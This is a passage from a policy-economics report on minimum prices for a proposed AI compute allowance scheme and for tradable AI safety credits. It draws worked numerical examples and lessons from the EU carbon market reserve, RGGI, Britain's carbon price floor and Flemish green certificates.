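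The fixed threshold is now likely to change. In April 2026, the European Commission's *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026) announced a proposal to stop cancelling allowances altogether. The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* explains that a larger reserve would leave more allowances for possible release in the next decade. The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on a different position in September, which would suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then set the threshold at 800 million.

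Negotiators agreed on a threshold of 700 million on 20 October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*. Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reports that the Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, but that the Council still has to adopt it. Until then, the 400 million threshold remains in force.

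The reserve held 400 million allowances on 1 January 2026, and an intake of 190 million would by itself bring it to about 590 million. The old threshold would cancel the whole increase, while the new one would keep it all for possible later use. In the compute example, the same choice determines whether the 30 allowances are cancelled or stored.

### How a rule based on quantity can backfire

Firms save allowances either because they have more than they need or because they expect a shortage. The number in circulation is high in both cases, but the price is low only in the first. Eunews reports European prices of €80 to €100 a tonne between 2022 and 2026, though they dipped well below that in early 2024. The reserve kept withholding allowances at these prices, whereas a price floor of, say, €30 would have withheld none.

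Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox*, found that under the European rules, a policy that firms expect to reduce their demand for allowances in the distant future can increase total emissions. Firms that expect to need fewer allowances later save fewer today, so the reserve withholds fewer and the EU cancels fewer.

A simple version of the rule produces the same effect with compute. Suppose demand is low this year and developers know it will be high next year. For every two allowances they save, the authority cancels one from next year's auction. If they save *x*, this year's price is 2 + 0.1*x* million dollars. Next year they have 120 − *x*/2 new allowances and *x* saved ones, so the price is 8 − 0.05*x* million dollars. They save until the two prices are equal, which happens at *x* = 40 and a price of $6 million. The authority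 cancels 20 allowances, and developers use 220 units over the two years.

Now suppose the government announces a safety requirement that will make every unit of compute worth $3m less next year. Next year's price becomes 5 − 0.05*x*, and developers save only 20 allowances. The authority cancels ten allowances instead of 20, so announcing the restriction raises the two-year total by ten units of compute, to 230. If the requirement instead applies only this year, this year's price is 0.1*x* − 1, developers save 60 allowances, and the total falls to 210.

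The table compares this rule with a $5m reserve price whose unsold allowances the authority cancels. Developers can save freely under both.

| Government policy | Two-year total, rule based on savings | Two-year total, $5m reserve price |
|---|---|---|
| No new requirement | 220 | 240 |
| Requirement that lowers demand next year | 230 | 210 |
| Requirement that lowers demand this year | 210 | 210 |

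With a reserve price but without the requirement, the market price is exactly $5m in both years, so the authority sells every allowance. If the requirement lowers demand next year, developers want 90 allowances this year and 120 next year at $5m, and the authority withholds 30. A fall in demand reduces the total number of allowances sold, whenever the fall happens. The price reflects information about expected demand that the number of saved allowances doesn't.

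This example assumes that developers look ahead and predict demand correctly, which real firms do imperfectly. However, Holt and Shobe's experiment suggests the same conclusion, since a reserve price worked better than adjusting auctions to the number of allowances saved.

The reserve was also easier for the EU to adopt because nobody had to agree on a price, and it can spread when markets link. According to National Law Review's *UK and EU Conclude Negotiations on Linking Their Emissions Trading Systems* (2026), the United Kingdom will remove its auction reserve price when its market joins the European one, which the two sides intend for January 2028. A British stability reserve, initially holding 29.5 million allowances, will replace it. The designers of a compute scheme that might later link to a foreign one should therefore find out early which kind of rule their partner will accept.

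### The missing comparison

The auction results show that minimum prices were binding, that authorities sold fewer allowances as a result, and that prices in RGGI and in California and Québec later rose above the minimum. Whether the minimum caused the later rise or reduced emissions can't be determined from these results.

The RGGI allowance price rose to $4 at the 23rd auction in March 2014, the first under new rules that cut the annual cap from 165 million tons to 91 million. JD Supra's *Sold-Out RGGI Auction Triggers Cost Containment Reserve (Which Sells Out, Too)* says the new rules "undoubtedly explain" the price. That explanation is reasonable, and it makes it unlikely that the unsold allowances of 2010 and 2011 were the main cause.

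The effect on RGGI's total is also uncertain. If the states had sold those allowances below the reserve price, firms would probably have saved many of them, because they already had more than they needed. But the states later reduced their caps by the number of allowances that firms had saved from the early years. If a firm had bought one of the unsold allowances in 2011 and saved it, the states might therefore have cut a later cap by one allowance. In that case, the reserve price changed how the states removed the surplus and how much money they raised, but had little effect on long-run emissions.

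To measure the effect, researchers would need a similar market without a minimum price, or one where only some participants faced it. The RGGI states provide no such comparison because they all used the same reserve price at the same time. The 2016 lawsuit in California doesn't provide one either, because it challenged the whole scheme and not just the minimum price.

The Ministry for Regulation's *2026 Emissions Trading Scheme limits and price control settings for units* compares three options for New Zealand's scheme from 2027 to 2031 and projects similar emissions under all of them. Because private holders have a large stock of units, even a complete halt to auctions may not change emissions for several years. A compute scheme could face the same delay if it let developers build up a large stock of allowances before introducing a floor.

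### A rule for the compute scheme

Before its first auction, the authority should decide what happens to unsold allowances. In the running example, with quarterly auctions, it could sell to every bidder who offers enough to win and at least $5m, even if some allowances remain unsold. It would offer those again in later auctions the same year. After the year's last auction, it would keep at most ten in a reserve and cancel the rest. It would sell from the reserve only when the price reaches $6.8m, and only for use in that year. It would cancel any allowance that has been in the reserve for a year, and it would not raise a later cap to replace cancelled allowances.

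Offering unsold allowances again within the year is harmless because the annual cap still limits the total. It also lets developers buy more if demand turns out to be higher than they expected in January. If 30 allowances are offered in the first quarter and developers buy only 20, the remaining ten are available if they need 40 in the second.

The size of the reserve follows from the most computation that the authority will accept in one year, *H*. Developers can use the annual cap *K*, their saved allowances *S* and the reserve *R* all at once, so the rule needs

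*K* + *S* + *R* ≤ *H*.

Suppose the cap is 120 units, developers may save 20 allowances, and the authority will accept the use of up to 150 units in a year. The reserve can then hold ten allowances, because developers could use no more than 150 units even in the breakthrough year. If the danger instead begins at 126 units and developers may save five allowances, there is no room for a reserve, and the authority should cancel every unsold allowance at the end of the year.

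The ban on replacing cancelled allowances is necessary because an authority could otherwise undo a cancellation by issuing new allowances later. New Zealand's government decides each year how many units to sell. It reduced the quarterly volume from 1.5 million in 2025 to 1.3 million in 2026, so it has not replaced the units that lapsed, but the power to set annual volumes would let a government do so. A compute authority may have good reasons to raise the cap later, for instance if safety research succeeds, but it should base that decision on evidence about the danger, not on the number of unsold allowances.

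The authority also needs a procedure for changing the rule, and any change should apply only to allowances that it auctions after giving notice. The EU's experience shows how tempting it is to change the rules when a reserve holds valuable allowances and energy prices are high. Developers will pay more for the available allowances if they expect cancelled ones to stay cancelled, but will wait to buy if they expect a government to release the reserve under pressure.

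## Applying a floor in one country under a shared cap

So far, one authority has controlled all 120 allowances. Suppose instead that two equal countries share the cap. Each auctions 60 allowances, and developers can use an allowance from either country. In a year of low demand, the *q*th unit of compute in each country is worth 14 − 0.2*q* million dollars, so allowances cost $2m and each country uses 60 units. One government, the home government, thinks $2m is too low and wants a price floor for its own developers.

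### How a national fee moves compute abroad

The home government charges its developers $3m per unit on top of the allowance price. If allowances still cost $2m, a unit at home would cost $5m and home developers would want only 45. Foreign developers would still want 60, leaving 15 spare allowances, so the price falls to $0.5m. Home developers then pay $3.5m per unit in total and use 52.5 units, while foreign developers pay $0.5m and use 67.5. Total use is still 120 units. Carbon economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one side of a waterbed makes the other side rise.

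How far the price falls depends on the sizes of the two markets. Let *z*ₕ and *z*<sub>f</sub> be the number of units by which the home and foreign countries reduce their use when a unit costs $1m more. If the fee rises by d*t* and the allowance price changes by d*p*, home use falls by *z*ₕ(d*p* + d*t*) and foreign use by *z*<sub>f</sub>d*p*. Total use stays at the cap, so these two changes add up to zero, which gives

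d*p*/d*t* = −*z*ₕ/(*z*ₕ + *z*<sub>f</sub>).

With equal countries, the allowance price falls by half of the fee. In a closed scheme, *z*<sub>f</sub> is zero and the price falls by the whole fee, as before. If the country has a tenth of the market, the price falls by a tenth of the fee. A small country can therefore easily make compute more expensive for its own developers, but developers abroad use every unit that its developers give up.

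The exception, again, is a fee high enough to make allowances worthless, which in the example means $4m or more. With a $5m fee, home developers use 45 units and foreign developers use 70, so the total falls to 115. If the home country had less than a seventh of total demand, no fee could lower the total, because foreign developers would use the whole cap if allowances were free.

The $3m fee raises the home government's revenue from $120m to $187.5m and cuts the foreign government's from $120m to $30m. Foreign developers gain slightly more than their government loses, because they get cheaper allowances. Counting developers and treasuries together, the home country loses $16.9m and the foreign country gains $5.6m. The policy therefore costs the two countries a combined $11.25m without reducing computation. It could also increase total harm. If a unit does $5m of harm at home but $6m abroad,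 where safeguards are weaker, moving 7.5 units abroad adds $7.5m of harm.

### Cancelling allowances or requiring more of them

*Kill Bill or Tax* (Böhringer and Fischer, 2020) compares three policies for countries in the European carbon market, one of which is a national fee. The home government could instead cancel some allowances, by withholding them from auction or by buying and retiring them, or it could require its developers to surrender more than one allowance per unit.

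If the home government cancels 30 of its 60 allowances, the price rises to $5m in both countries and each country uses 45 units. If it instead requires 1.5 allowances per unit at home, developers there need more allowances and bid up the shared price to about $3.4m, so a unit costs them about $5.1m.

| Home policy, low demand | Allowance price | Cost of one more unit at home | Home use | Foreign use | Total use | Home government revenue |
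|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2m | $2m | 60 | 60 | 120 | $120m |
| $3m fee | $0.5m | $3.5m | 52.5 | 67.5 | 120 | $187.5m |
| $5m fee | $0 | $5m | 45 | 70 | 115 | $225m |
| Cancel 30 allowances | $5m | $5m | 45 | 45 | 90 | $150m |
| 1.5 allowances per unit | $3.4m | $5.1m | 44.6 | 53.1 | 97.7 | $203m |

Böhringer and Fischer prove that this ranking holds generally. For the same home price, cancelling reduces the total most and a fee reduces it least. The ranking by revenue is the reverse, provided the country emits at least as much as it auctions.

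Cancelling allowances leaves the home country $127.5m worse off. Home developers use 45 units but the country has only 30 allowances left, so they buy 15 from abroad for $75m. They also lose 15 units of compute worth $52.5m. The foreign country gains $22.5m.

Requiring extra allowances shifts less money abroad than cancelling allowances does. It removes about 22 units from the total and costs the home country $78m, while removing the same number by cancellation would cost it $82m. The two countries together would lose less under cancellation ($69.5m instead of $73m) because it keeps the price the same in both.

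With straight demand lines, the extra-allowance rule raises the shared price only until a unit at home costs half of what the first unit is worth, as Fischer and Böhringer show in *Emissions floor price options for EU member states*, an earlier draft of the paper. In the compute example, the cost reaches that level, $7m, at about 1.94 allowances per unit and a shared price of $3.6m. If the ratio rises further, home developers cut back so much that they need fewer allowances in total, and the shared price falls.

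### Which policy a government would choose

Böhringer and Fischer then simulate the European market as it was in 2018, with a price of €15 a tonne, and let one country at a time choose a home price between €15 and €100. A country that considers only its own costs of cutting emissions and trading allowances does best to leave the price at €15. If Germany also valued avoided climate damage at €25 a tonne, it would raise its price to €21 by cancelling allowances or to €26 by requiring extra ones. The gains would be similar, at €455m and €488m respectively. Smaller countries such as Sweden do better by cancelling, because their emissions are too low for an extra-allowance rule to absorb many allowances.

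The choice changes if governments are short of money. In the next table, each euro of public revenue is assumed to bring an extra 25 cents of benefit, for example because it lets the government cut a harmful tax.

| Country acting alone | Gain from a fee | Gain from cancelling | Gain from requiring extra allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €501m | €480m | €946m |
| United Kingdom | €263m | €238m | €530m |
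| Netherlands | €265m | €174m | €411m |
| France | €916m | €193m | €497m |
| Sweden | €566m | €129m | €369m |
| Austria | €346m | €134m | €343m |

France, Sweden and Austria would choose the fee, even though it leaves European emissions unchanged. No country in the simulation could make allowances worthless by setting a domestic price of up to €100. At €45, Germany would have withheld its whole allocation for cancellation and would have to buy allowances with taxpayers' money to cancel more.

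The simulation assumes that each government auctions all its allowances, which overstates the revenue. It also leaves out the market stability reserve, which matters for all three policies.

### Britain's carbon price floor

The United Kingdom introduced a national floor while it belonged to the European carbon market, as Leroutier (2021) describes in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*. From April 2013, power stations in Great Britain paid a tax called Carbon Price Support on top of their European allowances. The government set the rates in advance to fill the gap between its target and the European price it expected, aiming for a total of £30 a tonne by 2020. The European price was much lower than expected, and in 2014, after businesses complained about electricity costs, the government decided to freeze the tax at about £18 a tonne. The tax, which was designed to vary, became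 fixed, and the total price stayed below the planned floor. Even so, British power stations paid five times as much for carbon as their European competitors in 2016.

Between 2012 and 2017, coal's share of British electricity generation fell from 40% to 7%. To estimate how much of this was due to the tax, Leroutier compared Britain with a weighted mix of five other European countries whose power emissions had followed a similar path before 2013. Ireland made up almost half of the mix. British power emissions were on average 20.5% to 26% lower per year than the mix's, a total difference of 143 to 191 million tonnes over five years. The lower figures exclude the effects of other British policies, including the conversion of coal plants to biomass, and of possible spillovers into the comparison countries.

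Leroutier also applied the method to 13 countries without the tax, and none diverged as sharply from its comparison group as Britain did. With only 14 countries, Britain would have a 7% chance of ranking first at random, so this test alone is not very strong evidence. The timing also supports an effect of the tax, since the gap widened most as the tax rose.

Abrell and colleagues, whose work Leroutier discusses, found a reduction of 26 million tonnes from 2013 to 2016, compared with Leroutier's 100 to 120 million for the same years. They counted only large coal and gas plants that ran throughout the period, so they missed the effect of closures. Gugler and colleagues found a reduction of about 39 million tonnes from 2013 to 2015, which is within Leroutier's range for those years.

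These figures don't measure the effect on total European emissions. If the cap was fixed and firms eventually used every allowance, the tax only moved emissions elsewhere or into later years. Leroutier argues that emissions abroad rose little at first, because the market had a large surplus and firms probably saved the allowances that Britain no longer needed. But a saved allowance can still permit a tonne of emissions later, so whether the British tax reduced the total depends on what happened to the surplus.

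The UK left the European market in 2021 and set up its own. In April 2026 the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson announced that the tax would end in April 2028, saying it had "done its job" because the grid no longer used coal and the UK market now had a tighter cap (Tomlinson, 2026). ICAP notes that the auction reserve price, £28 in 2026, would then be the only floor left. But the UK has agreed to drop the reserve price when it rejoins the European market, which it intends to do in January 2028. If both plans go ahead, the UK will have no national carbon price floor.

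The order of these changes affects who collects the money. ECIU's *Government to scrap Carbon Price Support* (2026), a comment from a British think tank, warns that if the tax ends before the markets link, British electricity exports will face EU carbon charges at the border. The EU would receive revenue that Britain could have collected. Under the current plan, the markets will link three months before the tax ends.

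### How Europe's cancellation rule changes the answer

Since 2023, the EU has cancelled allowances when its reserve holds too many, so the long-run cap depends on how many allowances firms save. *Understanding overlapping policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2019) describes the waterbed as "punctured". If a British power station's spare allowance stayed in circulation while the reserve took 24% of the surplus each year, about three quarters of it would have moved into the reserve after five years, and the EU could then cancel that share. This is an upper estimate, since cheaper allowances also lead some firms to save less and emit more.

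With the surplus at its 2026 level, saving one more allowance reduces the following year's auctions by one. The EU would cancel the withheld allowance under the 400 million threshold but keep it in the reserve under the proposed 700 million threshold.

The second way a national policy can lose its effect is through trade in products. A carbon price for British power stations leads Britain to import more electricity, and foreign power stations emit more to supply it. *Understanding overlapping policies* calls this internal carbon leakage. Let *L* be the share of the home reduction that reappears through such trade, and *W* the share of the remaining reduction that the allowance market undoes. The total then falls by

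(1 − *L*)(1 − *W*)

for each unit cut at home. If *L* is 10% and *W* is 50%, a cut of 100 units at home reduces the total by 45.

*L* was probably small for Britain. Leroutier cites an estimate by Guo and Newbery that extra electricity imports from France and the Netherlands undid only 0.9% of the British reduction between 2015 and 2018. Net imports rose from 2% of consumption before the tax to 5% afterwards, but the capacity of the undersea cables limited how much Britain could import.

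Timing also matters. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, find that some national policies bring extra reductions elsewhere while others raise total emissions. Under the simplified reserve from the previous section, which cancels one allowance for every two that developers save, both outcomes can happen when demand is low this year and high next year.

| Home policy, known to developers this year | Two-year total |
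|---|---|
| None | 220 |
| $3m fee this year | 215 |
| $3m fee next year | 225 |
| Cancel 10 allowances this year | 213.3 |
| Cancel 10 allowances next year | 206.7 |

A fee this year leads developers to save 50 allowances instead of 40, so the authority cancels five more. A fee next year works like the future safety requirement in the previous section: developers save only 30, the authority cancels five fewer, and total compute rises. The rule also changes the effect of national cancellation. If the home government cancels ten of this year's allowances, developers save fewer, and the total falls by only 6.7. If it cancels ten of next year's allowances instead, developers save more, and the total falls by 13.3. A government choosing between a fee and cancellation therefore needs to know how the shared scheme responds to saving.

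### Cloud computing across borders

Compute can move more easily than electricity. A developer can send a training job to a foreign data centre over the internet, so the small leakage from Britain's power sector is weak evidence about leakage in AI.

Suppose the home government charges its $3m fee on all computation in its territory, and moving a job abroad costs nothing. Developers then run all 120 units in foreign data centres, allowances still cost $2m, and the fee raises no money. A rule requiring 1.5 allowances per unit fails in the same way. Cancelling 30 allowances still reduces the total to 90, because an allowance then costs $5m in both countries and developers gain nothing by moving. In practice, the shift abroad would take time because foreign data centres would need enough spare chips and electricity.

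The home government could instead charge companies based in its territory for all their computation, including what they run abroad. This restores the original result of 52.5 units for home developers and 67.5 for foreign ones. But it gives companies a reason to move their headquarters, or to have a foreign affiliate train a model and then license it.

A country could instead charge for the computation behind every AI service sold at home, wherever it ran, and exempt exports. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Ritz, 2021) classes the British floor as a supply-side policy, which shifts production abroad, and a carbon consumption tax as a demand-side policy, which displaces imports. Like the consumption tax, a charge on AI services sold at home would give developers no reason to relocate. It would be hard to administer, because the authority would have to know how much foreign computation went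 into each service and divide a model's training compute among customers in many countries. It would also leave the waterbed effect in place, because foreign customers could still use any allowances that home customers gave up.

### Countries outside the cap

Cancelling allowances limits compute abroad only in countries that are part of the scheme. Suppose a third country has no cap, but running a unit there costs developers $4m more because electricity is less reliable and contracts are harder to enforce. No developer will then pay more than $4m for an allowance. If the home government cancels 30 allowances in a low-demand year, developers use the remaining 90 and run another ten units in the third country. Total compute falls to 100 units instead of 90, and the allowance price rises only to $4m.

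The cap itself is at greater risk in a high-demand year, when allowances would normally cost $8m. At $4m each, the cost of leaving, developers want 160 units, so they use all 120 allowances and run the other 40 units outside the cap. The cost of leaving therefore acts as a price ceiling that no authority chose, with no limit on how many units developers can run outside.

The member countries could raise the extra cost of leaving. If they control the supply of advanced chips, they can restrict how many the third country receives. They can also charge for services that use computation from outside the cap, much as the EU does for the carbon in some imports. In the example, raising the cost of leaving from $4m to $8m would bring total compute back to 120 in the high-demand year. Both measures require the members to track chips or computation in countries that have not agreed to report either.

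### What an agreement between governments would have to fix

A common floor would cost the home country much less than a floor it applied alone. If both countries apply a $5m reserve price, each withholds 15 allowances and uses 45 units, and neither has to buy from the other. Each loses compute worth $52.5m. Suppose every unit does $5m of harm, shared equally between the two countries. The combined cut of 30 units then benefits each country by $75m, for a net gain of $22.5m.

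If the home country cancels all 30 allowances itself, it still gets the $75m benefit but pays $127.5m, so it loses $52.5m. The foreign country does nothing and gains $97.5m. Acting alone, the home country would do best to cancel only about three allowances. Each government would therefore prefer that the other do the cancelling, so the agreement has to commit both to the floor before either learns that demand is low.

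The choice between a fee, a reserve price and a higher allowance requirement matters less with a common floor. Böhringer and Fischer note that the three policies become identical if every member acts together. Each can bring the two countries down to 90 units, although the allowance price and the division of revenue differ.

The governments also need the same rule for deciding who must surrender allowances. If the home country covers computation on its territory and the foreign country covers computation by its own companies, a home developer that uses foreign chips needs no allowances, while a foreign developer that uses home chips must surrender them to both governments. Covering computation where the chips are is easier to check because an inspector can visit a data centre. Under a common floor, this rule also gives developers no reason to move between members.

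Some governments may want a higher price than the common floor. The agreement should say whether they may cancel their own allowances, and it should forbid other members from issuing replacements. European law is unclear on this. Member states may tax carbon and buy allowances to retire them, according to Böhringer and Fischer, but under the rules they "shall auction" their allowances, and a national reserve price might conflict with that.

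Members can also leave, as Britain did. If the home country withdrew and the shared cap stayed at 120, foreign developers could use the home country's allowances as well as their own. In a low-demand year they would want only 70 units even at a price of zero, so the scheme would no longer restrict anyone. The agreement should therefore reduce the cap by a departing member's 60 allowances and cancel any that its developers have saved.

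## Setting a minimum price for tradable safety credits

A floor under the price of allowances works by withholding permission to do something risky. Because the authority wants more safety work, a floor under the price of safety credits instead requires someone to buy that work.

### What a credit scheme needs

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for tradable AI safety credits, so the design here borrows from existing certificate markets. The closest AI proposals use the tax system. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) from ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes a 25% tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) combines rewards for safety research, tax credits for customers who buy safe AI, and escalating tax penalties for companies that don't comply.

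To turn such rewards into a market, the authority has to define a unit of safety work, appoint someone to verify the work, require each developer to hold credits, and penalise those that hold too few.

Spending is the easiest thing to measure, but a credit for every million dollars spent would reward a wasteful project as much as a good one. The authority would also have to decide what counts as safety research. ARI lists eight qualifying kinds, including alignment and security but also data privacy and governance. Developers would earn credits through whichever kind was cheapest, and much privacy work probably does little to prevent a catastrophe.

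ARI also requires companies to spend more than they did the year before, which should exclude some of the work they would have done anyway. But a company can get around this by changing when it spends. A company that spends $100m every year gets nothing, while one that alternates between $50m and $150m spends the same on average and can claim at least $25m every second year.

In the example below, a credit stands for a finished piece of work that meets a published standard. The work might be an independent test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or a new safeguard that another team has reproduced.

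The verifier could be a private company. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) recommends private regulators under government oversight, but leaves open how they would certify AI systems. *Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market and finds that some ways of paying regulators attract good ones, while others do harm. Incentives that set regulators and companies against each other damage the market, and rewarding regulators for deterring unsafe behaviour works much better. In a credit scheme, a verifier that earns a fee for each credit it approves has a reason to approve too many. The authority could instead assign verifiers at random, pay them a fixed fee, and have a second verifier repeat some of the checks.

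Suppose each developer must hold half a credit for every unit of compute it uses, so developers need 60 credits in total if they use all 120 allowances. The penalty is $6m for each missing credit. This roughly caps the credit price at $6m, since a developer that cares only about cost won't pay more than the penalty.

### Why a credit floor needs a buyer

Suppose the *S*th credit costs 0.05*S* million dollars to produce. Firms produce credits until the last one costs as much as it sells for, so if developers must hold 60 credits, the price is $0.05m × 60 = $3m. If better tools then halve the cost to 0.025*S* million dollars, the price falls to $1.5m. Developers spend $90m on credits instead of $180m, but they still hold 60, so the amount of safety work hasn't changed.

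To keep the price at $3m, the authority has to find buyers for 120 credits, because firms will keep producing credits until the last one costs 0.025 × 120 = $3m to produce. It can buy the extra 60 itself for $180m, or double the obligation and make developers buy them.

The price floor can't hold if the obligation is fixed and there is no extra buyer for surplus credits. Firms with unsold credits would undercut one another until the price was back at $1.5m. A legal minimum price would leave them with credits they couldn't sell, as happened in India's certificate market. The authority could stop certifying credits after the sixtieth, which might keep the price up, but developers would then pay more for the same amount of safety work.

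The extra 60 credits cost $135m to produce, or $2.25m each on average. Society gains if they prevent more than $135m of harm. The remaining $45m of the authority's $180m is profit for the producers. Producers also receive $90m more from developers for the 60 credits that developers would have bought anyway.

In general, if the *S*th credit costs *mS*, the floor is *f* and the obligation is *R* credits, the authority has to buy

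*f*/*m* − *R*

credits at a price of *f* each. The table shows how its bill grows as safety work gets cheaper.

| Cost of the *S*th credit | Price without a floor | Credits produced at $3m | Credits the authority buys | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05*S* | $3m | 60 | 0 | $0 |
| 0.04*S* | $2.4m | 75 | 15 | $45m |
| 0.025*S* | $1.5m | 120 | 60 | $180m |
| 0.005*S* | $0.3m | 600 | 540 | $1,620m |

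Buying back allowances at $5m could never cost more than $600m, but this bill has no upper limit. A budget would cap it, but the price could then fall below the floor. For example, with $60m the authority could buy only 20 credits at $3m each, and when the cost is 0.025*S*, the other 60 would sell for $2m each.

Doubling the obligation costs the public nothing directly, but it affects compute use as well as safety work, because a credit requirement acts like a fee on each unit of compute. At half a credit per unit and $3m per credit, the fee is $1.5m, so in a low-demand year the allowance price falls from $2m to $0.5m and developers still use 120 units. At one credit per unit, the fee would be $3m, which is more than the 120th unit is worth in such a year, so developers would use 112 units and hold 112 credits. The credit price would then be $2.8m, slightly below the floor.

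A price floor for allowances can also lower the price of credits. With the original cost of safety work, a $5m reserve price for allowances reduces compute in a low-demand year to 80 units. Developers then need only 40 credits, and the credit price falls from $3m to $2m. To also keep credits at $3m, the authority would have to buy 22.5 of them for $67.5m.

### Guaranteed prices in Flanders

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has tried a guaranteed minimum price on a large scale. Its market in renewable electricity certificates started without one in 2002, and the government added minimum prices in a series of changes starting in 2004, as Moorkens, Dams and colleagues describe in *Green Electricity Certificates in Flanders* (2013). Producers earn certificates for the electricity they generate, and electricity suppliers must hand in enough certificates each year or pay a penalty.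 A second market covers combined heat and power (CHP) plants, which also use the heat from generating electricity.

Elia, which runs the Belgian high-voltage grid, explains that network operators must by law buy certificates at the guaranteed minimum price. They resell the certificates, mostly at auction, and pass their losses on to electricity customers. The operators are therefore the extra buyer that a credit floor needs.

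For solar power, the minimum price was higher than the €100 penalty, according to *Rapport met betrekking tot het toezicht op de verkoop van certificaten*, a report by the Flemish energy regulator VREG. Suppliers had no financial reason to pay that much for a certificate, so solar producers sold to the network operators. Similarly, if the floor for safety credits were above the $6m penalty, the authority would end up buying every credit.

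The price of solar panels fell, but the minimum price for certificates remained generous and people installed far more panels than the government had expected. By 2012, the market had a lasting surplus of certificates. Van Humbeeck, Bollen and Al Marchohi (2012), in *Renewable Electricity Certificates in the Flanders Region*, report that market prices fell and some existing plants shut down. They estimate that the solar minimum made the scheme about 15% less efficient than a pure quota system with the same 2020 target. They attribute a loss of roughly 30% to the single certificate price for all other technologies, which applied regardless of how much support each needed. These estimates are rough because the regulator did not keep or release all the data, but they suggest that the floor wasn't the scheme's largest source of inefficiency.

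The minimum price for solar certificates also hurt producers whose certificates had no minimum. Solar certificates took up part of the obligation, leaving less room for cheaper projects. A small version of the credit example illustrates this. Suppose developers can earn credits through evaluations or through interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), and the *s*th credit of either kind costs 0.1*s* million dollars to produce. At a price of $3m, firms produce 30 of each, which meets a total obligation of 60. Then the authority guarantees $5m per credit for evaluations only, and resells the credits it buys. Firms produce 50 evaluation credits, leaving room for only ten from interpretability research, and the market price falls to $1m. The authority loses $200m. Developers still hold 60 credits, but these cost $40m more to produce.

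The scheme's early years and the producers without a minimum show what happens to certificates when there is no floor. Moorkens and colleagues find that the market price followed the penalty until 2010, when the surplus began to pull the price down. Minaraad, the Flemish government's advisory council on the environment, reported that the surplus mainly hurt plants with no minimum or too low a minimum, and discouraged new investment. These plants sold into the same market as those with an adequate minimum, so differences in the obligation or the penalty can't explain why they suffered more. But the two groups used different technologies with different costs, and Minaraad described the problem without measuring the effect of a floor. Van Humbeeck and colleagues similarly conclude that investors got more of their security from the minimum than from the certificate market.

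The CHP market is a better test of a moderate floor. VREG gives a minimum of €27 or €31, depending on the age of the plant, and a penalty of €41. A surplus still built up. In October 2025, Elia auctioned 213,683 CHP certificates for €21.29 each, according to Elia's *Auctions and sale of Flemish certificates*. If it had bought them at those minimum prices, it lost between €1.2m and €2.1m on that auction.

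A drop in demand for certificates can add to a surplus even if producers do nothing different. Vlaamse Nutsregulator's *Certificatenmarktrapport 2020* (2021) reports that electricity use fell by almost 5% during the pandemic, which lowered the number of certificates suppliers needed. The government also exempted some energy-intensive companies from the CHP obligation in return for a payment to a public fund, and the CHP surplus grew. An AI authority could easily make the same mistake by guaranteeing a price for credits while exempting developers from holding them.

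Vlaamse Nutsregulator's *Certificatenmarktrapport 2023* (2025) reports that the number of new CHP certificates rose by 39% in the trading period that ended in October 2024, but that period lasted 18 months and the previous one 13, so the monthly number hardly changed. The problem was a continuing surplus. Over the same period, the monthly number of new renewable certificates fell by about 30%, and their price reached €110. They had already been scarce in 2022, when Vlaamse Nutsregulator (2022) found prices above the penalty. The same scheme therefore had too many CHP certificates and too few renewable ones relative to the obligation in each market.

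For several years, the Flemish government also bought some of the surplus certificates from the network operators and took them off the market. In the 2023–24 trading period, it instead compensated the operators for their losses from reselling certificates. Unused certificates expire after ten years.

Reselling lets firms that both produce and need certificates profit from the minimum price. Bollen and Van Humbeeck (2012), in *Competition Effects of the Renewable Energy Policy Reform in Flanders*, explain that such a firm could sell certificates to a network operator at the minimum price and buy them back for less on the market. AI developers would often both produce and need credits. In the credit example, the authority might buy all 120 credits for $360m. If it resold 60 at $1.5m each, its net cost would be $270m instead of $180m. It should therefore cancel the credits it buys.

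A long guarantee can also become too expensive for a government to honour. *Belgium's Flanders region wants to retroactively cancel green certificates* (pv magazine, 2022) reported that the energy minister planned to stop issuing certificates to about 1,200 owners of solar installations, ten years before their support was due to end. This would have saved around €1.2bn, or about €1m per owner. The minister said the installations had paid for themselves long ago. That may be a good argument against generous subsidies, but a firm deciding whether to build a safety team would have to consider that its government might later make the same argument.

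### Paying for paperwork

A guaranteed price for safety credits could fund reports that don't make anyone safer, because there is no meter for safety work. The Flemish regulator had difficulty counting certificates even though electricity can be metered. Certificates for combined heat and power also depend on how plants use their heat. After the regulator first published its count for 2019, late paperwork raised it by an amount equal to 7.9% of the total.

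Suppose real safety credits still cost 0.05*S* million dollars, but firms discover that verifiers also accept worthless reports, which cost the same to produce. At any price, firms now produce one worthless credit for every real one. The total supply is the same as if the cost of real safety work had halved, so the price again falls to $1.5m. An authority that looks only at the price can't tell whether safety work has become cheaper or verifiers are accepting worthless reports.

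Without a floor, developers hold 30 real credits and 30 worthless ones. With a $3m floor, firms produce 60 of each, and the authority spends $180m. The floor restores the 30 real credits that the worthless ones had displaced, but at a cost to the authority of $6m each. If the verifiers learned to reject worthless reports, firms would produce 60 real credits at $3m without any public purchases. The authority should therefore find out why the price fell before buying credits. If worthless reports cost $0.2m each and firms could write as many as they liked, no budget would be large enough to hold the floor.

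Telling safety research from ordinary AI research is hard even for an honest verifier. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the most serious objection to subsidies for safety research. He notes that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a company can appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

Arbel replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would make no sense for them to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. This is reasonable if a company has to spend the subsidy on new work. It is less convincing for credits, because a company could label research it was already doing as safety work and sell the credits for $3m each without diverting any money.

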